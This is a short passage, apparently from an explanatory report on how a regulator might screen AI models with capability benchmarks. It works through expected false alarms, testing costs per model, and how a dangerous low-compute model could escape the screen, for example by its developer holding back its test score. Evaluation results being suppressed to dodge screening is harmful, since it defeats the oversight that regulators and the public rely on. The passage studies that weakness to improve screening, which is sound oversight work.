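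Four false alarms is realistic, because if the agency flags scores above the top of a 95% range, it should expect to flag 2.5% of the 178 harmless models, or four to five. With separate tests for three independent abilities, it would flag about 13 and need more staff or stricter limits. Running one test on each of 180 models would cost up to $180,000, based on the suggested ceiling of $1,000 a test for EU screening benchmarks.

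The last dangerous model used little compute and did nothing unusual on the hacking test. It might be dangerous in biology instead, or its developer might have held back its score. The agency would probably find it only by testing a random sample of the models it did not select, or by hearing about it from someone outside.
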